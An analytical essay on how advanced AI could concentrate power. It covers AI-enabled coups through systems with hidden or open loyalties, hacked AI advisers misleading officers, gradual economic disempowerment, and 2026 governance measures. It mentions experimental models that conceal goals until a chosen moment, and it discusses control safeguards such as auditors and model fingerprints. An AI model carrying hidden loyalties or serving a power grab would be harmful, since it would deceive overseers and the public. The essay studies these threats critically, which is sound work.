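A ruler with an army of machines would need the help of few people, but someone would first have to gain control of that army. Davidson and colleagues argue that one person or a small group could do so, even in an established democracy. In what they call an AI-enabled coup, AI systems do the work for which past plotters needed human supporters. The systems they have in mind surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. When they published in April 2025, they thought existing AI was too limited to help much with a coup.

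### The argument step by step

Their reasoning can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who seize or rule a state have always needed many others to work for them, or at least to stay out of the way.
2. AI systems will become able to do the work of most of these people, including soldiers.
3. Armies, governments and AI companies will hand much of this work over to AI.
4. A small group will be able to direct enough of these systems. They may openly obey its leader, they may secretly obey him, or they may be far stronger than anyone else's.

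Therefore a small group could take over a state even if almost nobody else was willing to help.

The history of coups supports the claim that plotters have needed help. Kapp gave up within five days because officials and railwaymen would not work for him, and even Stalin needed policemen to arrest the Central Committee. The other premises are forecasts, and experts disagree widely about them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. The same researchers gave a 50% chance of AI automating all human occupations by 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap is mostly a reason to give little weight to either date.

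Davidson and colleagues call an AI system "loyal" if its developers have trained it to put a particular person's instructions first. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. In another, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system. Managers have it carry out any legal instruction because they think stricter limits would slow the work.

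South Korea's National Assembly had time to vote down martial law partly because soldiers carried out President Yoon's orders half-heartedly. Robots would have obeyed without hesitation unless their developers had trained them to refuse.

A plotter outside the chain of command has had to recruit people inside the army or government, any of whom could talk. If AI systems in those institutions had hidden loyalties to him, he would need no recruits. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies, because a system secretly loyal to one of them could help build its successors and pass the loyalty on. They point out that researchers have already built experimental models that conceal a goal until a chosen moment. These experiments make hidden loyalties plausible in principle, but they do not show that one could survive years of testing and retraining by people looking for it.

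A small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI systems could use them in place of experts. Projects the size of a war effort have needed an enormous staff. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and some of them had to know what they were working on. A small group with far better AI than anyone else could design weapons, look for loopholes in a constitution or break into military computers without having to tell a large staff what it was doing.

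| How the group controls AI | Whose help past plotters needed | How those people could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Systems openly obey one leader | Soldiers, police and officials | Refusing orders or carrying them out slowly |
| Systems secretly obey someone | Accomplices inside the army or government | Informing on the plot |
| Nobody else has systems as strong | Scientists, planners, hackers and lawyers | Resigning or going to the press |

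The group would not have to control every weapon. Successful coups have often used only a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside, since officers mostly want to be on the winning side. Davidson and colleagues imagine plotters hacking an AI adviser that most officers use and making it tell them all at once that the coup has already succeeded. The message would serve the same purpose as a broadcast from a captured radio station, but the AI would tailor it to each officer.

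After a successful coup, the new ruler could also use AI to replace the people who had helped him. Insiders removed most of the fallen dictators in Svolik's count, but a ruler whose guards and ministers were machines would have few insiders who could remove him.

### How large would the AI workforce be?

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a single AI project could command the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. They assume that each copy of the system thinks at human speed and needs as much computing power as a human brain, which they put at somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Their figures imply total computing power of about 10²³ operations per second, because:

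10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies

10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies

A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American worker works about 1,800, so each copy counts as nearly five people. The low estimate is a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide, and the high estimate is 2,500 times that number. The project could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do as much thinking in a day as a person does in thirty working days.

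The project would need a very large but not absurd amount of computing power. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the project would need the equivalent of 100 million of them. At up to 700 watts each, they would draw up to 70 gigawatts, about a seventh of average electricity use in the United States. Newer chips perform more operations with the same amount of electricity.

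The most doubtful assumption is that an AI system will get as much useful work out of each operation as a brain does. The enormous range in the estimate reflects only uncertainty about the brain, and doesn't account for the possibility that AI is less efficient. The table shows how much this matters.

| Operations the AI needs for the same work | Low estimate of workers | High estimate of workers |
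|---|---|---|
| As many as a brain | 5 million | 50 billion |
| 100 times as many | 50,000 | 500 million |
| 10,000 times as many | 500 | 5 million |

AI could also prove more efficient than a brain, and its best copies might be far more skilled than the average worker. But millions of copies of one system may all make the same mistakes, so they would lack the varied judgement of millions of people.

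The coup argument could still hold if these figures were much lower, because the size of the AI workforce matters less than whether AI can do the particular jobs in which people have been able to refuse to cooperate. Five hundred tireless experts would greatly help someone planning to get round a constitution, but even fifty billion could not hold a capital city without robots or human troops. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but cheap robots will be of little use to a plotter until they can do a soldier's job.

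### Does anyone have exclusive access?

So far, no developer has kept a long lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the top position on its index of AI capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading models.

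These figures count against the idea that one company already has abilities nobody else can match, but Davidson and colleagues expect the lead to grow once AI does most AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If AI also improved ten times as fast as now, a four-month lead would equal forty months of progress at the present rate. That is not much less than the time between GPT-2, a barely coherent model from 2019, and GPT-4, which could answer questions across most fields of knowledge. But competitors might start their own acceleration before the leader got that far ahead, and the time needed for chips and experiments could also slow progress.

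An open model also leaves its users far behind a large company. Someone who downloads one can run a few copies, but the workforce estimate assumes millions, which need data centres. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Competition between models can therefore be close even when very few organisations can run any of them on a huge scale.

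Developers have also begun to restrict access to their models' strongest capabilities. Fried (2026) reported on 1 September, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, that OpenAI would release GPT-6 Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full hacking and computer security abilities.

Access has since widened somewhat. In November, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model went first to a limited number of customers who test defences by attacking them. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in the wider Daybreak programme. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, organisations must prove their identity, accept limits on what they do and pass a review of their security practices,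 while individual researchers can join only by invitation.

OpenAI has a good reason for these limits, since attackers and defenders use the same skills. Its officials said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. A search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, turned up 948 problems. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners, who fixed them. Some security researchers complain that the restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed.

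Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend giving powerful hacking abilities first to people who protect critical systems, so a staged release is not in itself a step towards a coup. It reduces the danger from outsiders but not from insiders, because the company decides who gets access and its own staff can use a model before anyone else. The danger from insiders then depends largely on whether people outside the company can see what its executives do with the full version.

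GPT-6 Cyber is also far from being able to disable an army. Atom Heart Magazine reports that it solved all 11 scenarios in one outside evaluation, compared with 8 for Astra, and 90 of 288 challenges in a harder set, slightly fewer than Astra's 96. It solved none of the 15 hardest and could not break into fully hardened targets. Military networks are not all well defended, but a coup by hacking would require overcoming many of them at once.

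A company would also have to overcome its own government. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. In these estimates, which combine a simple model with gut feeling, most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points.

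These numbers are guesses, as nonplus makes clear, but the ranking fits the historical cases. Hitler, Stalin and Fujimori all began with an office that entitled them to give orders, while a company executive has no comparable authority over soldiers.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

There is already some evidence that AI helps people who hold such offices. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched reports of protests and other unrest in China with government purchasing contracts, and found that local police bought more facial recognition software after unrest in their area.

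It is harder to establish whether the software worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how willing people are to gather outdoors and which the police cannot influence. Weather that would normally have increased unrest led to less unrest where the police had bought more facial recognition.

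The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software, including products for private customers, and became more likely to export. By paying for tools of control, the government also funded innovation that could give it better tools.

This is good evidence that AI can help an incumbent keep order, though it concerns a government that was already secure. The police still had to question and arrest the people the cameras identified. In later work on trade, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. The technology may help those governments too, but a government that buys cameras during unrest may be tightening control in other ways at the same time.

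The cameras did not prevent the largest wave of protest in China for decades. In November 2022, after the period Beraja and colleagues studied, people in many cities demonstrated against the government's pandemic restrictions. Police used phone data and cameras to trace some of them afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance seems to make protest riskier but not impossible, especially when a grievance is so widely shared that people protest in many cities at once.

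Rulers can also use AI to watch their own officials. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. A ruler who wants to automate his bureaucracy has to overcome any resistance from the bureaucrats.

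Replacing people altogether would remove this problem. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that the police will never search their homes. An artificial presenter also cannot walk on to the set with an anti-war sign, as the Russian television employee Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of the federal government's operations within two years. Such announcements show what some rulers want but are poor evidence of how much AI can take over.

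### Would armies, factories or rival states get in the way?

Armies have strong reasons to be careful with weapons that choose their own targets. A faulty robot can kill the soldiers next to it, and officers will want to know whose orders it follows. Davidson and colleagues accept this but think competition could overcome that caution. If a rival's automated forces were winning, generals might decide that using a badly tested system was better than losing, and a warning about coups could sound theoretical. 80,000 Hours makes the same argument and adds that even rigorous testing might miss hidden loyalties.

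The objection is stronger when it rests on the officers' own interests. An army that hands its weapons to machines obeying only the president can no longer refuse him. Chinese officials fought off a system that merely monitored them, and generals have more means of resisting. But the German army helped Hitler against the SA in 1934 because it wanted to be rid of a rival, and it ended up swearing loyalty to him. A president could offer one service or faction control of the new weapons, and by the time the others objected, they might have little left to bargain with. Military caution will probably delay the danger, perhaps for a long time in peacetime.

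Physical limits are a more serious obstacle for plotters who start without an army. At present, anyone raising a private army would need many workers over a long time, and somebody would notice. In Davidson and colleagues' most extreme scenario, a company's AI and robots build factories, then build an army of small drones when the government tries to break the company up. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that automated factories would need no workers who might talk.

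Their reply is more convincing about design than about production. Drones need metals, batteries, test ranges and electricity, and a large factory is hard to hide however few people work there. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts very fast progress overall, but slower progress where research depends on expensive or slow experiments. A company could avoid having to hide its factories by building ordinary robots openly and converting them later, but it would still have to keep the government from noticing what those factories could make.

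*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) likewise argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. The paper is about AI that escapes human control and overthrows governments, so its conclusion does not fully apply to people using AI to seize power. For example, a president who misuses military AI already has bases, supplies and a legal right to command.

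Machines also need people to maintain them. Gunitsky argues that an automated autocracy would still depend on a small staff of engineers and data scientists, at least for the foreseeable future. The ruler would still need cooperation, but from different people. These staff could demand a lot in return for their loyalty if few others understood the system. A defender of the coup argument can reply that AI may eventually maintain itself. Until it does, the engineers could turn on the ruler, as Caligula's guards did when they murdered him.

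Rival states might intervene as well. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage by its rivals, including attacks on data centres. The threat is credible because AI depends on large, visible buildings. Fear of such attacks could stop a government from trying to use AI to dominate the world.

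Rivalry between countries is much less likely to prevent a coup at home. Foreign governments often recognise whoever controls the capital, and some might welcome a ruler who was busy suppressing his own people. Poland's neighbours exploited its political weakness instead of protecting its institutions. Rivalry also puts pressure on governments to deploy military AI quickly. It is therefore mainly an objection to a further claim by Davidson and colleagues, that a coup in the leading country could eventually give the plotters control of the rest of the world. Even 80,000 Hours, which shares many of their worries, thinks that a group that seized one government could still be far from making all the important decisions.

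### Which safeguards could work?

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules before AI can help much with a coup. They propose that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or give an AI a hidden loyalty. No single person should command enough military AI to overthrow the government. To ensure this, a military could put small groups of weapons under different officers, as armies do with soldiers, or require several people to approve an order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. More speculatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

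Training machines to obey the law would have been a weak defence in Germany in 1933. A law-following machine would probably have enforced the decree that suspended civil liberties. It would probably have enforced the Enabling Act too, unless it also considered that arrests had kept opposition deputies from voting. Such training would have worked better against the killings of June 1934, which had no legal basis at the time.

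Someone must also decide what the law means when people disagree. Developers could train every AI system to accept a committee's rulings, but Davidson and colleagues point out that the committee could then stage a coup. A human supreme court cannot do this, because people would ignore it if it declared itself the government. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing AI systems on a huge number of strange and disputed cases before deployment.

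Written rules do little if a senior executive can secretly change the system. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, that several people review any change to a model, and that separate teams control different stages of development. Developers could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that others could tell if someone had altered it. Military systems should have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

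The remaining safeguards are meant to give many people the information and means to resist. Developers would tell legislators from all the main parties what their models can do, and protect employees who report wrongdoing. Armies would buy AI from several independent developers. Davidson and colleagues advise against merging a country's AI projects into one unless this is necessary to reduce other dangers, because nobody outside the merged project would have the expertise to check its work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also proposes spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies.

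Buying from several developers makes a hidden loyalty in one company's systems less dangerous, but it also lets a government avoid any company that refuses a request. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot. The two disagreed over whether Anthropic could forbid the department to use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, as Davidson and colleagues note, but it can switch to a supplier with looser ones. Such terms restrain a government only if the other capable developers insist on them too.

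80,000 Hours doubts that safeguards would survive a determined leader, who might remove them when they became inconvenient. Davidson and colleagues agree that this is a real risk, but reply that removing some safeguards requires several parties to agree, and that others will be easier to defend if they do not slow down ordinary work. They also think many potential plotters are opportunists who would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. Powerful people also have a reason to support the safeguards, because none of them can be sure that the eventual plotter will be an ally.

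Opportunists are a good reason to have safeguards even if a determined leader could break them. The point about shared interest is weaker. Zinoviev and Bukharin also had an interest in restraining Stalin, but Zinoviev helped him against Trotsky, and Bukharin then helped him against Zinoviev. In El Salvador, constitutional limits did not restrain Bukele once his party replaced the judges.

But dismantling safeguards takes time and other people's help. A president who wants to merge the chains of command, dismiss the auditors and retrain the weapons needs engineers, officials and officers to carry out the changes, and each step alerts others. This protection is strongest while people still do most of the work of the army and government. If a country adopts safeguards only after machines have taken over that work, there may be nobody left whose refusal would stop the president from removing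 them.

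## Could AI concentrate power without a seizure?

Armies and governments could hand most of their work to machines without anyone planning a coup. Each step might save money or lives, and voters might welcome it. Eventually, governments might not need their citizens for anything. People could also give up power on purpose, by accepting a single authority over AI because they fear what many competing groups would do with it.

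### How people could lose their economic leverage

Kulveit and colleagues start by noting that people influence an economy or a state deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence it without trying, because little gets done unless enough people work, spend, pay taxes and carry out orders. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore mostly sell to people who earned their money by working.

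"Gradual disempowerment" is Kulveit and colleagues' name for what could happen if AI became better and cheaper than people at almost all of this work. No AI system would have to disobey anyone. The process would run roughly like this:

1. Companies that use AI undercut companies that employ people, so even reluctant employers have to automate.
2. Less of the economy's income goes to workers, and more goes to the owners of AI.
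3. The government collects less tax from workers and more from companies.
4. Educating people and keeping them healthy brings in little extra revenue, so the government has less reason to do it.
5. AI takes over much of the work of police, soldiers and officials, partly because rival states are automating too.
6. Citizens can no longer put pressure on the government by striking, and few people are left who could refuse its orders.

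Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on what happens to public spending. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling.

Suppose it costs a state 100 to educate a child, and doing so raises the child's lifetime earnings by 500. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets 150 back, so even Olson's stationary bandit would pay for schooling. If AI does most skilled work and education raises earnings by only 100, the state gets back 30 and loses 70, so the bandit would stop paying.

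The argument also requires votes to matter less, because a government that needs parents' votes might still keep the school open. Governments that lose elections leave office partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers would stop cooperating if they stayed. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, asked in an interview with 80,000 Hours what a government with an automated army and no need for workers would lose by cancelling an election. She thinks countries such as the United States would more likely keep holding elections than cancel them, with candidates competing over welfare payments while a small group decided foreign policy and investment.

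Redistribution would solve only part of the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could live well, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would then have economic leverage over its citizens, who would have none over the state. They distinguish this from a worse outcome in which AI operations outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

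*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar danger, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Are oil states a good comparison?

Countries whose governments already get revenue from something other than their citizens' work, such as oil, are the nearest thing to a test of this argument. The evidence that oil causes dictatorship is mixed, and Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund held over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the country is still one of the world's most secure democracies.

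Drago and Laine attribute this to the honest civil service and strong democracy that Norway had before it found oil. Hadshar suggests another possible explanation, which is that the Norwegian government still needs its taxpayers. By her rough figures, it gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If good institutions protected Norway, other established democracies have reason for optimism. They have much less reason if Norway was protected by its need for other revenue, because AI might eventually produce nearly all of a government's revenue.

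Norway alone cannot show which explanation is right. Alaska is a closer test, because oil provided most of the state government's general revenue for decades and the state kept holding competitive elections. But Alaska is part of a larger country whose courts and army do not depend on Alaskan oil. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, both examples in the essay, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that institutions made the difference.

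Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor around 1970, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

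Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. Oman's sultan had reason to fear a revolt, so he built hospitals and schools even though he did not need his subjects' taxes. A government that does not need its people's taxes therefore won't necessarily neglect them. Drago and Laine reply that such generosity is unreliable, and that a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would not have to fear a revolt. Their argument then depends less on tax and more on whether machines can replace police and soldiers.

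AI also differs from oil in ways that could make the problem better or worse. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to educate people for other work, while AI may keep improving. In many oil states the government owns the oil, whereas private companies own most advanced AI and can lobby against the taxes that would pay for everyone else's income. An ordinary rich country would have to change a lot to resemble an oil state. In 2022, corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A steep rise in that share, together with a fall in taxes on wages, would be an early sign that Drago and Laine were right.

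### Would people understand what was happening?

Almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including most people who are rich and powerful now. Hadshar argues that they might still fail to stop it, mainly because events might move too fast and people might not understand what is happening well enough to act together.

She expects people to rely increasingly on AI to select and explain the news, because there will be too much to follow unaided. A company or government could then slant the coverage its systems provide. Even without deception, organisations with the best models and the most data might understand events much better than everyone else. Voters living on state payments could also press for higher payments and give little attention to the courts and legislatures that would protect those payments later.

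Confusion would make the economic changes harder to resist, and those changes could make the confusion worse by giving AI companies more money to spend on influence. In Peru, one television channel that had refused Fujimori's bribes was enough to expose his government. A similar channel would be less useful if most viewers learned about its reports through assistants built by the company it was investigating.

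Hadshar acknowledges that this is the most speculative part of her case. Her interviewer pointed out that many people distrust AI and still get their news from established outlets. Hadshar replied that people also came to believe much of what they read on the internet, and that journalists and judges may matter more here than the general public. She also thinks AI could make checking facts much cheaper and leave people better informed. Much depends on whether independent organisations can afford AI systems nearly as good as those of the companies and governments they watch.

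### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and reorganising institutions around them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think human work will increasingly consist of directing and checking AI. If they are right, people will keep much of their leverage, and governments will have time to adapt.

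Their view has some historical support, since labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through electrification and the spread of computers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this pattern because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex work, whereas AI may be able to do the complex work too.

Institutions can also resist automation, as Chinese officials did when the Zero Trust system monitored them. But in 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to have AI agents run half of its federal government's operations within two years. If it succeeded, automation there would happen far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

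Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI were adopted slowly. If labour's share of American income fell from 60% by one percentage point a year, it would take thirty years to halve. Americans would vote in at least seven presidential elections in that time, so the outcome would depend on whether they used those elections to protect themselves.

Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that the American government could still tax AI companies, take them over or forbid automation, and argues that companies and moderate politicians will offer concessions to avoid such measures. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in the November 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed the unrestricted growth of data centres. Trump responded by telling communities to make the companies pay, but said he would keep pushing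 for construction. Voters could therefore influence the terms on which data centres are built, though it is too early to say whether they can change the policy of building more.

Some workers could even gain leverage for a time. Hadshar thinks AI may replace office workers well before manual workers, whose wages could rise in the meantime. Manual workers could use that period to demand lasting protections. The Prussians of 1815 also had bargaining power, but they accepted a promise that their king never kept.

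*Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on a forecast about the technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The reader who questioned the Norwegian comparison objected that an AI capable of every job would probably be dangerous in itself, so the world might never settle into mass unemployment under a few stable owners. Both points make a smooth slide from good jobs to powerlessness only one of several possible futures, but neither refutes the argument about incentives.

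### The case for a single authority

Some people fear a race between AI developers more than a monopoly. Their argument resembles Hobbes's. Each company or country might prefer to test its systems longer but worries that a less careful rival will overtake it. If all of them accepted one authority, none would have to rush, and that authority could also stop small groups from using AI to design weapons.

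Suppose, with invented figures, that ten projects each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With only one such project, the chance would be 2%, and it might be lower because the project would have no reason to hurry.

The calculation leaves out the danger from the authority itself. Locke mocked people who would protect themselves from polecats and foxes by accepting a lion. A monopoly might also be more careless, since no rival could find its mistakes. Partly for these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands and would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse.

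The disagreement is largely about whether those defences can keep up. Supporters of centralisation think AI will be able to invent new kinds of weapon, and that nobody can prepare a defence against each of them in advance. If so, and many people had such AI, the only way to stay safe would be to watch all of them closely. Whoever did the watching would have much the same power that distributing AI was meant to prevent. If attacks still require rare materials, large laboratories or many helpers, governments can focus on those and leave AI more widely available.

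### Would secure power make a ruler kinder?

An argument that circulated online in 2026 goes further: one person with complete control of an obedient, superhuman AI would probably rule well. Its premises are that most people wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers were cruel mainly because they feared rivals, wanted their subjects' wealth or acted on bad information. On this view, a ruler with such an AI could not lose power, would have more wealth than he could use and could always get honest advice. He would give up almost nothing by being kind, and he would have centuries to reconsider his mistakes.

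The point about information has some historical support. In the late 1950s the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Nikita Khrushchev to triple its meat deliveries in a year. Officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which crippled production afterwards. An honest adviser could have warned Khrushchev of this.

The evidence on security is less favourable. Augustus had many opponents killed while fighting for power and ruled more mildly once he had won. But Stalin had most of the Central Committee arrested and shot years after he had defeated his main rivals, and Melnick and colleagues found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they rule. A defender of the claim can answer that Stalin never felt safe and that none of these leaders was truly secure. No ruler in history has been truly secure, so the historical record cannot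 confirm the claim either.

There is also a plausible reason to expect the opposite. People behave decently partly because they live among others of similar power, whose anger, help and good opinion matter to them. A ruler who needed nobody would be free of those pressures as well as his fears. His AI could tell him the truth, but only if he wanted to hear it, and he could order it to flatter him instead.

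The person who ends up in control is also unlikely to be typical. Hadshar suggests that a struggle for power might favour people who have sadistic tendencies or little empathy, if those traits go with a desire for power. Even the optimistic argument includes a 1% to 10% chance of a truly horrible ruler for the people most likely to gain control, though this estimate is presented as very uncertain.

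Suppose each leader has a 10% chance of being cruel. If people choose one permanent ruler, there is a 10% chance that cruelty never ends. If they instead choose a new leader for each of ten terms, the chance of at least one cruel leader rises to 65%, but on average only one of the ten terms is cruel. The average amount of cruelty is the same in both cases, but only people who can remove their leaders can learn from a bad one and try again, by shortening his term or changing how they choose the next.

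Some people would object even to a kind ruler. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. Having a few AI projects that could check one another would reduce this problem, though they might also collude or race each other. The 2026 proposals are meant to slow the race without creating a single ruler.

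### Evaluators, auditors and summits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Later that month the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, and the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI. The table compares how each arrangement affects authority.

| Arrangement | Who gains authority | Who can withdraw | Who can check compliance |
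|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | The evaluators gain access, but the company still decides | The company | The evaluators |
| White House accord | Company boards and, informally, the president | Any company | Auditors hired by the companies |
| US–China agreements | The two governments | Either government | Neither government has announced a method |

Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can see things that outsiders can't, including an attempt to give a model a hidden loyalty. They restrain executives only if they can report their findings to someone with the power to act on them.

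Coordinating the pace of progress is harder, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Like Hobbes's covenant, coordination works only if everyone joins, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. An agreement among the leading companies would also give a handful of executives joint control over how fast everyone gets new AI, and could protect their companies from new competitors.

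The White House accord relies on AI companies to supervise themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The companies promised internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes it as voluntary and says the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

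On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board will "aim" to meet by the same date to review compliance. These deadlines make broken promises easier to notice, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, and a company that disliked an audit could leave the accord without breaking any law.

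These controls are also mainly about AI systems that behave unexpectedly, for example by accessing computers they should not. A model that followed a chief executive's instructions to help him gain power might pass such a test. The government has its own reasons to be lenient with the companies. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Because the accord has little legal basis, the president largely determines how much pressure the companies face, and he could use that pressure to make AI safer or to win favours.

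The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for the United States and China to communicate about AI incidents. Before the leaders' next meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A warning about a serious accident could help both countries without requiring either to obey the other.

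After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or how they would work. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. The two governments kept competing, and the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week.

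The one specific commitment Bessent described, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, is that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. This could reduce the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake, but it would be hard to verify, because inspecting a drone cannot show who approved its orders. It also offers little protection against a coup, because one loyal officer would satisfy the requirement, whereas past rulers needed thousands of soldiers to obey.

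An agreement that actually limited AI would require each government to supervise its own companies closely, so a safer relationship between the two countries could give their leaders more control at home. At the briefing where he announced the guardrails, Trump said he would not allow American companies to put data centres in other countries. If he enforces this ban, companies will be unable to spread their data centres across several democracies as a safeguard, and a company that refuses a president's demands will have no computers beyond his reach.
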